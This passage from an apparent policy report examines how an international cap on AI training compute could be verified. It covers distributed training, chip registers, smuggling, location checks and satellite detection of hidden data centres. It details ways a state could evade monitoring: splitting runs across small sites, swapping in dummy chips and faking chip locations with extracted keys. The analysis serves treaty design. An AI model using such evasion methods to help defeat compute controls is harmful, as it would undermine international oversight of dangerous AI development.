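A cap could itself slow the erosion somewhat. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes work by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances had needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. Researchers limited to small runs might miss the next large advance, or fail to recognise it. But the evidence is only a literature review and small-scale experiments, and a cap does nothing about methods that researchers have already published.

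If the compute needed to reach a given capability fell threefold each year, the parties would have to lower the limit on undeclared clusters from 16 H100s to five after one year and fewer than two after two years to keep the same margin. Barnett (2026) argues in *The Closing Window* that limits on compute would probably become unworkable if this trend continued until a single consumer graphics chip could train a catastrophically dangerous model. Complete custody of chips would not solve this problem, because a register of hardware would not show who knows a better algorithm.

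### Training across many small sites

The MIRI limit applies to each cluster, but the cap applies to a training run. A hundred clusters of 16 chips contain 1,600 H100s, which would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week if they could work together as well as one data centre. Until recently they would have been far slower, because of the communication needed between clusters.

In ordinary training, each chip or group of chips processes a different batch of text, and the changes they calculate for the model are combined after every step. For a model with 100 billion parameters, a full set of changes, stored as 16-bit numbers, takes up about 1.6 × 10^12 bits. Sending it over a 100-megabit household connection would take more than four hours, and a training run has many thousands of steps. Data centres avoid this delay because their internal links run at 400 gigabits per second or more.

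Low-communication methods have the sites exchange data less often. In DiLoCo, introduced in 2023, each site trains its own copy of the model independently for, say, 50 steps, and then the sites average their changes. This cuts the traffic fiftyfold, and compressing the data cuts it further. With 150-fold compression, the four-hour transfer takes under two minutes, and in newer versions the chips keep training during the transfer.

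The methods have advanced quickly. In a 2025 paper cited in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Kryś and colleagues reported start-ups training models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, but thought it unclear whether such methods could keep up with the frontier. According to Rahman, the largest published DiLoCo-type run by May 2026 was Covenant-72B, which had 72.7 billion parameters and used 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly half the MIRI cap. Its chips spent 94.5% of their time computing. The model matched the quality of Meta's Llama 2 70B, an ordinary model from 2023, after training on much less text.

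Rahman then asked what a well-funded developer could do in up to two years with sites that each stay within the 16-chip limit and have 100-megabit connections. The answers come from a simulator that Rahman fitted to published experiments.

| Target training compute | Sites needed | Hardware cost | Compute for the same quality in one ordinary cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10^24 |
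| 10^25 | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10^24 |
| 3.8 × 10^25 | 625 | $441 million | 1.2 × 10^25 |
| 10^26 | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10^25 |

The targets in the first column already allow for the losses from spreading training across sites, and the two-site run exceeds its target by about 30%. Copies of a model that train separately drift in different directions, and the average of two good solutions can be worse than either. In Rahman's model, this drift causes the main loss in most runs, leaving between 15% and 90% of the useful compute. Infrequent averaging loses another 2% to 10%, and compression about 1%. In the larger runs, the last column is lower than the first because a small site does not have enough memory for a very large model, so the developer trains a smaller one on far more text than is efficient.

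Rahman concludes that distributed training can get around every existing or proposed threshold. That seems right for a cap of 10^24 FLOP, since two small sites are enough and lose only a fifth of their compute by being apart. At 10^25, spreading out roughly triples the cost. At 10^26, the limit on cluster size is a much greater obstacle. The 4,706 sites needed hold about 75,000 H100s, which in a single place could do about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP in two years, nearly fifty times as much. A 16-chip limit therefore protects the strict cap that MIRI proposes less than it would protect a looser one. However, a cheater who trains at 10^24 gets a fairly modest model, at least until better algorithms can produce a stronger one with the same compute.

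The figures for large runs are rough. Rahman fitted the main efficiency terms to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 copies, then extrapolated up to 300 times in model size and 250 times in the number of copies. The simulator also assumes an unlimited supply of fresh training text and sites that always report on time. Its run lasts two years, which gives other governments plenty of time to notice something. Rahman says that six-month runs would still pass the thresholds, but the cheapest set-ups would then need at least four times as many chips. However, Covenant-72B did better than several of the simulator's original assumptions, which gives the estimates some support.

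Such a network would be illegal under the MIRI agreement, because chips that work on a job together count as one cluster wherever they are. But it would be hard to find, and Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic is likely to fail. A limit on memory would help somewhat, raising the cost of a 10^25 run by about half and requiring about five times as many sites to train a model of the same quality. Scher and colleagues' definition of a covered cluster now includes a memory limit of 1,280 gigabytes, the amount that 16 H100s hold.

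Tracking chips is the more promising response, as Scher and Thiergart also argue, because a run can move to smaller buildings but still needs the hardware. A distributed run needs more hardware than a centralised one, and more people to install and maintain it. Complete custody would deal with distributed training on hidden chips almost entirely, provided that it covered clusters below the 16-chip limit, which the MIRI draft mostly leaves unregulated. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports a more pessimistic view from a critic named Mueller, who considers AI compute "just distributed computing" and thinks that governing it would take total control of the world's computing infrastructure. He would be right if ordinary computers were enough for a forbidden run, but as long as such a run takes specialised chips costing millions of dollars, the parties have a much narrower set of hardware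 to control.

### Computation that a cap on new training may miss

A government could also gain forbidden abilities by further training a published model instead of training a large one from scratch. If it started from a model trained above the cap, such as DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, most of the computation would already be done. The MIRI agreement's post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP is about 2.5% of the computation used to train that model. Sixteen hidden H100s could perform that much in about ten weeks, and a thousand could do it in 28 hours. According to Rahman, post-training is also easier than pre-training to spread across sites. Complete custody would leave the government no hidden chips for this work, but custody records would not reveal further training on declared chips, so detecting it would require verifying how those chips are used.

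A cap on training compute must specify which parts of reinforcement learning count. In this kind of post-training, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program or person scores them, and the developer adjusts the parameters to favour whatever scored well. Generating a token takes two operations per parameter, and learning from one takes six. If the model generates ten tokens for every one it learns from, the attempts take 20 operations per parameter and the learning takes six, so a developer who reported only the learning would leave out more than three quarters of the work. Scher and colleagues define a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters, and they list reinforcement learning by name. Their definition probably includes the attempts, but they should say so. Better custody of chips cannot settle a dispute over what the rule means.

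Distillation, which means training a small model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher), exposes a similar gap. Suppose a student with 10 billion parameters learns from 100 billion tokens of its teacher's writing. By the usual formula, its training takes 6 × 10^21 FLOP, which is below the level where the MIRI agreement requires approval. If the teacher uses 400 billion parameters on each token, generating that text takes 8 × 10^22 FLOP, about thirteen times as much, but on most readings this is inference and does not count towards the cap. Inspectors would see the training data, and could at least object, only if the run were large enough to need approval. Since distillation mainly passes on abilities that the teacher already has, it matters most once a dangerous model exists. A perfect custody record would do little to prevent it, because every step could take place on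 properly registered chips doing work that the treaty allows.

Heavy computation at run time is the hardest of these to fit under a cap. Current "reasoning" models do better when they produce long chains of intermediate work or try a problem many times, so a developer can make up for some missing training by using more computation on each answer. The MIRI agreement deliberately permits inference on existing models, which its drafters consider safe. Barnett accepts that more run-time computation could raise abilities to a dangerous level and that governments might then have to monitor inference too. If reaching that level took a great deal of computation, only large clusters could supply it, and those would already be monitored. That defence weakens as models need less computation to run. Tadepalli uses an estimate that the compute needed for a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science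 falls by a factor of about 3.2 each year.

Small clusters matter far more once someone has trained a dangerous model. Barnett notes that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. In principle, 16 H100s at the utilisation assumed above could generate almost 7 billion tokens a day with a 100-billion-parameter model, though real systems are less efficient. Complete custody would limit the number of running copies only if it covered very small clusters and the treaty restricted what they could run. Custody would not show whether a government had deleted the model, because the weights of even the largest open models take up only about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary disk. Barnett worries most about models that can do AI research, since a hidden copy could use inference alone to look for more efficient training methods, and each one it found would reduce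 the number of chips needed for the next forbidden run.

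## Can the world's AI chips be counted and tracked?

No government or agency keeps a register of the world's AI chips, so a treaty would have to create one. New chips come from a few known factories, where inspectors could record each one before it leaves. Chips already sold are scattered among many owners, so inspectors would have to record those site by site.

### The chips already sold

The best public substitute for a register is a set of estimates by Epoch AI, which infers sales and ownership from company accounts, analysts' reports and news coverage. Koopmanschap and Barten, who use these estimates to analyse hidden capacity, report 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole. The rest belong to smaller known companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and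 Barten expect that more work would trace much of this remainder, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

These figures are almost certainly in H100-equivalents, not physical chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google's computing power at about five million H100s, or roughly 25% of the world's total, which implies a total of about 20 million. It also puts China's share at just over 5% at the end of 2025, which fits the figure of 1.12 million. The number of physical chips must be smaller, because newer chips are faster than the H100. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts one Google TPUv7 as 2.3 H100s. A treaty needs both numbers, because inspectors count physical chips but the cap limits the number of operations used in training.

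The total is also well out of date. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power sold each quarter doubles about every nine months. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped roughly 800,000 of Google's TPUs, equivalent to two million H100s in computing power, or a tenth of the entire stock at the end of 2025. On the same page, Epoch AI estimates from customs records that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips China makes itself.

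Epoch AI did not design its data as an inventory of chips. Most of the 90% intervals in its *AI Chip Sales* span a factor of about two. The dataset covers five chip designers and does not subtract chips that owners have retired. The ownership data count a chip when the seller books the revenue, which can be on delivery to a server assembler, and they do not show which country the chip is in. Knowing who owns a chip does not establish where it is, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that Epoch AI's catalogue of large data centres covers only 15% of the total. The data on China are even less complete. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its figures on Chinese AI clusters as a lower bound because so much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque.

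Small percentage errors matter because the total is so large. One per cent of 20.2 million is about 200,000 H100-equivalents, which at the working rate used earlier could reach 10^24 FLOP in under an hour and a half and 10^26 in about six days. The MIRI draft limits undeclared clusters to 16 H100-equivalents, less than a millionth of the total. Estimates from sales figures will never be that accurate, so subtracting the declared chips from the estimated total cannot show that a state has declared everything, although it can expose a very large false declaration.

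### Lessons from nuclear accounting

The IAEA has the same problem with plutonium and uranium. It divides nuclear plants into areas, and in each one the operator periodically measures everything present, typically once a year. The agency then checks a sum:

material unaccounted for = opening inventory + receipts − shipments − closing inventory

The agency compares the result with a "significant quantity", roughly the amount a state would need for a first bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. For plutonium this is 8 kg.

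The sum would be zero if measurements were perfect and nothing were stolen, but plutonium dissolved in acid and spread through kilometres of pipe is hard to measure. A large reprocessing plant separates about 8 tonnes of plutonium a year, so a 1% measurement error would amount to 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. With an error that large, a bomb's worth could go missing without showing in the accounts, and a plant that had lost nothing would often appear to be short by that much. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its plant at Tokai was 206 kg short after about 25 years of operation. Recalculation cut the gap to 59 kg, still seven significant quantities, and nobody found evidence of theft. Where accounts are this imprecise, inspectors rely on seals, cameras and a permanent presence, and they take inventories more often so that less material passes through between counts.

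Chips are much easier to count than dissolved plutonium, because a chip is either in its rack or missing, whereas someone could remove half a per cent of a plutonium solution. In this respect, chips resemble the sealed fuel assemblies at an ordinary power reactor, which inspectors count and identify by number.

Inspectors also do not need to examine every chip. If a site declares 10,000 chips but has replaced 100 with dummies, inspectors who pick 300 serial numbers at random and test whether those chips work have a 95% chance of finding at least one dummy. Detection is harder when a state takes a few chips from each of many sites. Finding at least one of 130 dummies spread evenly through 20.2 million chips, with the same confidence, would take about 465,000 tests.

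The figure of 130 comes from working out a significant quantity for chips. If inspectors would notice missing chips at the next inventory, the cheater has to finish training before then. The number of H100s needed is therefore the cap divided by what one chip can compute between inventories:

| Time between inventories | H100s needed for 10^24 FLOP | For 10^25 | For 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 390 | 3,900 | 39,000 |
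| 90 days | 130 | 1,300 | 13,000 |
| 1 year | 32 | 320 | 3,200 |

How accurately chips must be tracked depends far more on the compute cap than on anything the inspectors do. The MIRI draft sets the cap at 10^24 FLOP and has states update their chip registers at least every 90 days. Inspectors would have to keep the number of untracked H100s worldwide below 130, because that many could reach the cap between updates. With a cap of 10^26 FLOP, they could lose track of 13,000, and about 4,700 random tests would probably find at least one of the missing chips.

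Chips are also harder to track than nuclear material because the number that matters shrinks as algorithms improve. A significant quantity of plutonium, roughly the amount needed for a bomb, stays the same from year to year. With algorithms improving threefold a year, the equivalent number of chips would fall from 130 to about 14 after two years.

A state can also take chips out of their racks the day after an inventory, use them for 80 days on a forbidden training run, and return them before the next inventory while keeping the trained model. Periodic counts should reveal when plutonium has been used in a bomb, because it will still be missing at the next inventory, but they can't detect the use of chips that have been returned. Chips therefore need seals or cameras that work between visits.

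Chips are also harder to identify than plutonium, which emits radiation that inspectors can measure. Someone can copy a chip's printed serial number onto a gaming card. A better test is to have the chip sign a random message with a secret key built into it, or to time it on a calculation that a weaker chip would do too slowly.

### Following a new chip from the factory

Custody of new chips avoids the problem of the opening inventory, because every record begins at a factory.

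| Step | What a custodian would record | How chips could leave the record |
|---|---|---|
| Logic fabrication | Silicon wafers started; good and faulty chips cut from each | The factory reports good chips as faulty, or a false customer places the order |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory stacks made, and who received them | The maker sells stacks to an unmonitored packager |
| Packaging and testing | Parts used; serial number and key of each finished processor | The packager reports working processors as test failures |
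| Server assembly | Which processors are in which server | Staff send finished servers to a front company |
| Sale and shipment | Buyer, carrier, seals and arrival | A broker reroutes the crates |
| Installation | Rack position, confirmed by a count on site | The buyer installs only some of what it imported |
| Resale or relocation | Confirmation from both owners and both sites | A failing company sells its servers without reporting it |
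| Destruction | Serial numbers, checked by a witness | An owner passes off a dummy as the broken chip |

The first step is most like the reprocessing plant, because some chips on every wafer are defective. Suppose a plant processes 20,000 wafers a month, each with room for 80 large chips. If inspectors misjudge the share that works by ten percentage points, their count will be off by 160,000 chips a month. To avoid this error, they would need the test results for each wafer, which manufacturers guard closely because the results reveal how good their process is.

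Memory shipments provide a check on reported chip counts. The 80-gigabyte H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so a packager that receives five million stacks and reports 900,000 H100s has to explain what happened to the other 500,000 stacks. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* describes a similar way to test its sales figures, by comparing the memory, packaging and wafers those sales would require with estimates of supply. A cheater would have to falsify the books of several companies, some of them in other countries, and keep them consistent.

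False customers have already defeated controls at the first step. In 2024 TSMC stopped supplying the Chinese chip designer Sophgo after a chip it had made for Sophgo turned up in a Huawei AI processor. TSMC knew how many chips it had made and who had bought them, but not where they would go next.

Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking would work at any scale, because inspectors would follow each chip individually and the supply chain has so few firms. They grant that the fewer chips a cheater needs, the easier it is to steal them in transit. They also think nobody can currently build a secret factory for frontier chips, because such plants are too large and complex. A report from the think tank CNAS (2026) partly supports them, saying that new manufacturing capacity takes years to build even when demand far exceeds supply. The argument is convincing for Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands,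 whose firms have foreign customers and deal with foreign regulators, but less convincing for a state that makes chips for itself.

### China's own factories

China is coming to rely more on its own AI chips. Epoch AI's ownership study found that during 2025 Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China, at least on paper. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a data centre in Inner Mongolia that runs on Huawei's own processors, with the computing power of about 81,000 H100s. TSMC's records would now be little help in counting the chips at a site like that.

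Estimates of how many AI chips China can make differ because they look at different parts of the supply chain. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* looks at logic production. It conservatively estimates the advanced capacity of SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and says that devoting all of it to Huawei's AI processors would yield tens of millions of chips a year before packaging. But Huawei lacks the memory those chips would need. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* argues that even if Huawei increased its output a hundredfold by 2027, it would produce less than half as much as Nvidia.

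China's gap with Nvidia in chip output matters to export policy but does little to help enforce a treaty, because a cap is an absolute number. A country with one fiftieth of Nvidia's output still makes far more chips than a forbidden training run would need. The shortage of memory does help inspectors decide what to count. While memory is scarce and logic chips are plentiful, counting memory stacks gives a tighter upper limit on China's total production than counting wafers. That will become less true towards 2028, when Epoch AI expects Chinese memory production to have grown and the performance of each chip to start mattering more. According to SemiAnalysis, Huawei is also building its own factories, so inspectors would need access to more than SMIC's.

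### What smugglers have shown

The closest thing so far to a trial of chip custody is the set of American export controls that have restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and would be roughly a third of China's computing power. The Chinese total given earlier does not include these chips. Nvidia and its partners sold them, so the ownership data presumably lists them under other buyers, and tracing a chip through that data may not show where it actually is.

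The lower end of the range is based on known cases. The indictments and press investigations that Epoch AI collected allege that about 157,000 chips were diverted or went missing, equivalent in computing power to 282,000 H100s. Two cases account for nearly 90% of that.

In the larger case, US prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers through a front company that sent them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors explicitly allege only that $510 million worth arrived, and they have yet to prove their case. If the allegations are true, the chips disappeared from the records after assembly, with the help of people inside the supply chain.

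The second case is an example of material unaccounted for. Megaspeed, a cloud provider based in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors between 2023 and late 2025. When Nvidia catalogued the company's sites, it found about 86,000. The missing 50,000, mostly of a newer generation, are equivalent to around 111,000 H100s, enough to perform 10^26 FLOP in about eleven days. A count can show that chips are missing but not where they went. These may be in a warehouse, in China or somewhere else, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

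Epoch AI raises its estimate from 282,000 to 660,000 by accounting for undetected smuggling. It assumes that investigators have detected between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a middle value of 25% based partly on research on tax evasion. The diversion cases give a median of 530,000, while a separate calculation, based on the number of black-market dealers in China and the volume each one handles, gives about 700,000. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024 alone, and the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents in total. These estimates support one another less than independent ones would, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI took much of its dealer model from it.

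Single inspections have done little to stop smuggling. One order of 2,400 chips, arranged by a broker who calls himself William, was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation, yet Epoch AI still lists the order in its table of diverted chips. Government enforcement has been understaffed and slow. In 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls for the Commerce Department, had one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Epoch AI notes a long gap between the bureau's hold on Supermicro's shipments to the front company and the public indictment. To get more help from insiders, the Senate passed a bill in May 2026 that would reward people who report illegal exports, according to *Warner, Rounds Legislation to Prevent Smuggling of American Semiconductors into China* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office.

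It is debatable how much of this would apply to a treaty. Export controls never required anyone to keep a record of each chip to the end of its life, and reselling restricted chips is legal inside China, so the Chinese government had no reason to help. A government that had signed a treaty would be obliged to cooperate with the others, so ordinary smuggling should fall. But if the government itself were the buyer, it could offer smugglers customs clearance, false end users and protection from prosecution, which Megaspeed and Supermicro's employees could not count on.

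### Timing a chip's reply

American legislators now want chips to report where they are. In the usual design, a server at a known location sends the chip a random number. The chip signs it with a private key stored inside and sends it back, and the server times the round trip. Light covers about 200 km of optical fibre in a millisecond, and the signal has to go both ways, so:

maximum distance ≈ 100 km × round-trip time in milliseconds

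A chip that replies to a server within 3 milliseconds is at most 300 km away if the signal travels through fibre, or 450 km if it travels by radio, which is faster. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. A cheater can delay a reply, which makes the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it arrive sooner than physics allows. The method can therefore prove that a chip is near an approved place, but a slow reply doesn't show whether the chip is far away or the reply was delayed.

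Timing a chip's signed replies gives only a rough location, which is more useful for customs enforcement than for treaty inspection. Cables do not run straight, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign, so each millisecond of unexplained delay adds 100 km to the radius within which the chip could be. The method can distinguish Singapore from Shanghai, about 3,800 km away, but it cannot reliably distinguish Hong Kong from neighbouring Shenzhen, or a declared data centre from a warehouse across town. Separating two buildings a kilometre apart means timing the round trip to about ten millionths of a second. In practice, that requires a trusted server inside the declared building and someone to guard it.

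The key is the main weakness against a state. Scher and Thiergart point out that anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location by having a computer in the approved place sign on the chip's behalf. They think location reporting probably needs better protection against tampering, either in newly made chips or in a secondary processor fitted beside existing ones. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the legislation, says that chips already transmit data on temperature and power use, and that adding a location check requires minimal technical change. These views can both be right, because software may be enough against a broker with a warehouse but not against an intelligence service with a chip laboratory.

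Chips that stop replying are also a problem, because they may have failed, lost their connection, been switched off or been moved to a secret site. If one chip in a thousand is silent at any moment, a stock of 20 million will include 20,000 silent chips, more than enough for a training run of 10^26 FLOP within 90 days. Inspectors would have to visit nearly all of them or explain their silence in some other way.

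Nvidia is the company furthest along in deploying location tracking for chips. In late 2026 it said it would require certain cloud providers outside the United States to use its technology, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. No government yet uses such a system to verify a treaty.

The Chip Security Act would require location verification for exported chips within 180 days, according to PolicyRisk's *Chip Security Act*. Within a year, the Commerce Department would also have to assess further measures, including protection against tampering. A House committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, as FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* records. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the bill would allow verification through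 facility inspections, company statements or timed signals. Relying on an owner's statement would do little to stop a company like Megaspeed.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet the mandates, but they put nothing in writing and Nvidia has not confirmed it. *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities*, from the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law, warns that a location function could give attackers a new way into the systems that use the chips. A treaty would increase that worry, because each government would be running chips that respond to the other's servers. China's internet regulator already summoned Nvidia in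 July 2025 over suspected back doors in one of its chips.

The act is not yet law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that congressional leaders have agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. If passed, the act would apply only when chips leave the United States or change hands abroad. It would not cover the 72% of AI compute that has ended up in America, or anything Huawei makes. It would therefore test the technology on only the smaller part of what a treaty has to cover.

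Even perfect tracking of new chips would not cover chips already sold. Those would matter less over time, because AI hardware generally lasts only several years. But a government that hid 10,000 H100s before the register opened could use them to reach 10^26 FLOP in only 117 days, so the other parties could not wait for the chips to wear out and would have to find the building that housed them.

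## Can hidden data centres be found without a right of entry?

A government that suspects its treaty partner of hiding AI chips can search from outside, with satellites, public records, intercepted communications and spies. Most of these methods reveal a building or the people around it, but few reveal anything about the chips inside, so the search tends to produce a list of suspicious buildings. The length of that list depends mostly on how large the hidden site is and how hard its owner has tried to hide it.

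| Method | What gives the site away | What the searcher needs from the host state |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images, visible and infrared | Cooling equipment, substations, power lines, waste heat | Nothing |
| Aircraft and drones | The same signs, in finer detail and from the side | Permission to fly |
| Electricity records | A large load that hardly changes between day and night | Help from its power companies |
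| Procurement notices, building permits, sales records | Orders for chips and cooling plant; construction plans | Nothing if they are public, otherwise access |
| Signals intelligence | Network traffic and staff communications | Nothing |
| Ground sensors | Vibration, noise, electromagnetic emissions | Access to land nearby, unless agents place them secretly |
| Spies and whistleblowers | People who built, supplied or run the site | Nothing, though legal protection helps whistleblowers |

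### Heat and cooling

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat that has to leave the building, so a site's cooling equipment can be used to estimate its power. Epoch AI's *Data Centers*, a public catalogue of the largest AI sites, does this using permits and high-resolution satellite images, then works out computing capacity from the power and the likely chips. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* also uses satellite images to study this kind of site.

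Both projects look at very large data centres, whose owners rarely try to hide them. Epoch AI warns in 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* that some sites are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together provide a lot of computing power.

Koopmanschap and Barten explain how cooling equipment reveals a large data centre. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 MW and fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, but it needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, against 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a modest building looks odd. At 1 MW, designers use air-cooled chillers, long metal boxes also found on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. At 100 kW, the whole installation fits into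 a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

Infrared images also become less useful as sites get smaller. Landsat 8, a civilian satellite, records heat in squares about 100 metres across. If a 10 MW site released all its heat within one square, that would be 1,000 watts per square metre, about as much as strong midday sun. A 1 MW site would release a tenth of that and a 100 kW site a hundredth, which is hard to distinguish from the heat of warm roofs and car parks. Cooling towers also carry off much of their heat as vapour, so the satellite detects less than these figures. Satellites with finer thermal cameras do better, but someone still has to point them at the right place.

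Some data centres would show very little from above, whatever their size. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) says outside methods would probably struggle to detect data centres that are underwater or otherwise concealed, if their owners also keep good security. It also raises the possibility of hidden rooms inside AI data centres. These may be harder to detect by satellite, because an analyst would expect to see cooling towers at such a site, and only someone who compared the building with its plans could find the extra room.

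### Electricity and paperwork

A training cluster draws almost the same amount of power around the clock, while an office uses much less at night. Power companies can see a steady 10 MW load in their records, but smelters, chip factories, paper mills, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also run continuously. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 cryptocurrency mines in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, or an average of 75 MW each. A foreign government would usually need the power company's help to get the records, and a state that is cheating may own the company.

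Satellites can help find the largest data centres without a right of entry. Scher and colleagues point out that a data centre with hundreds of thousands of chips needs transmission lines like those of an aluminium smelter, which are visible even in publicly available images. A builder could bury the lines, but the digging would take a long time and would be visible in satellite images. Scher and colleagues suggest sending inspectors to all aluminium smelters to make sure nobody has converted one into a data centre. That is sensible, but it requires the right of entry that satellite monitoring was supposed to replace.

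A site that generates its own power can stay out of the power company's records, but it still gives off heat, and burning fuel adds more. Koopmanschap and Barten note that policies under which data centres supply their own power may make on-site generation normal. A private power plant would then look less suspicious.

Purchase records can reveal a data centre before it starts operating. Data centres need many specialised components besides chips, so the makers of cooling and electrical equipment may know of a project that no chip seller has recorded. Even armed forces leave such records. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* draws on thousands of AI-related procurement documents that the Chinese military published over three years, and finds that the military was buying advanced American chips. However, the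 military chose to publish those documents, and it could make its important purchases in private.

Even open societies are not transparent about data centres. Cleanview, which sells data on planned data centres, reports in *How we identified 500+ planned data centers* that the United States has no public queue for them like the one for power plants. Developers often work through holding companies with meaningless names for as long as they can; Meta used one called Wildcat LLC. Since developers use shell companies for ordinary commercial secrecy, finding one is weak evidence of a treaty violation.

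### Intercepted signals and human sources

A training cluster gives signals intelligence little to intercept. The heavy, regular traffic between chips stays on cables inside the building. Only an occasional data set or software update crosses the site's boundary, and an operator can prevent even that by disconnecting the cluster from outside networks. Intercepted conversations between managers or suppliers might reveal more than the cluster's network traffic.

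Ground sensors can pick up the vibration of pumps and fans, so they are useful for underground sites. Koopmanschap and Barten describe them as a tool for confirming a suspicion, since they work only near the site, and damping the vibration could defeat them.

The best source may be the people involved in a large project, since any of its researchers, technicians, builders or equipment sellers might talk. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful for checking on another state at every cluster size from 100,000 H100-equivalents down to 16, and spies and interviews as somewhat useful across the same range. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about small sites, because these employ fewer people and leave fewer traces. They seem right about the sites themselves, since sixteen H100s fit in two ordinary servers, which a couple of technicians could install in an afternoon. But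 a forbidden training run also needs researchers, and a state that splits its chips among many small sites may need more staff in total, so the number of people who know about the project matters more than the number at any one site.

Scher and colleagues also assume that governments would adopt such a treaty only when concern about AI was widespread, so some insiders would want to report a secret project. This is plausible for a company's project but less so for a government's, because a government would choose people it trusted and could punish them or their families. They reply that even a carefully compartmentalised state project involves many people.

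AI progress may make human sources both more valuable and harder to run. *Espionage in Our AI Future* (2026), an article published by the CIA, argues that AI will make technical collection cheap but also spread disinformation and noise, making people with direct knowledge more valuable. It also notes that counterintelligence services could use AI to predict where foreign officers will meet their sources.

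### How small a site can a search find?

Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable detection at about 10,000 H100-equivalents, for sites that nobody is deliberately hiding.

| Site, in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | If nobody hides it | If a state hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Detectable | Hard to hide, but nobody can rule it out |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite | Nobody can rule it out |
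| 1,000 | 1 MW | Much harder; resembles a hotel or hospital | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

The 10 MW figure is based on one small piece of research, Joshua Clymer's *Data Center Classifier* (2025), a program that tries to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every site above 10 MW in its sample but missed all four below that size (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW). They do not say how many large sites the sample contained or how often the program mistook other buildings for data centres.

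Such a test leaves a lot of room for error. If the sample had 20 large sites and the program found them all, it could still miss up to 14% of large sites in general, at 95% confidence. With ten sites, the figure would be 26%. A program that finds half of all small sites could also miss all four in the test. The program was not tried on any site between 3.2 and 10 MW, so its detection rate could drop sharply anywhere in that range.

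Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. Their threshold has some independent support, because cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. The outcome is much less certain when a state hides a site. Their only upper limit on the largest hidden cluster is the number of chips without a traceable owner, about a million, which would be enough for any forbidden training run so far proposed.

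### Newer chips fit into smaller sites

Satellites detect heat and equipment, so their limit is really a number of megawatts. The amount of computing behind that number keeps growing as chips do more work per watt. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 MW, so 10 MW would run about 7,700 of them. A GB200 NVL72, an Nvidia rack from the generation after the H100, holds 72 chips and draws about 120 kW. Each chip does roughly 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, so:

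72 × 2.5 ÷ 0.12 MW = 1,500 H100-equivalents per MW

Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives figures for a real site with several generations of Google's chips. The site had an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents on 237 MW in September 2026, or 840 per MW. For the third quarter of 2028, Epoch AI projects 904,000 on 395 MW, or 2,290 per MW.

| Hardware | H100-equivalents on 10 MW | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
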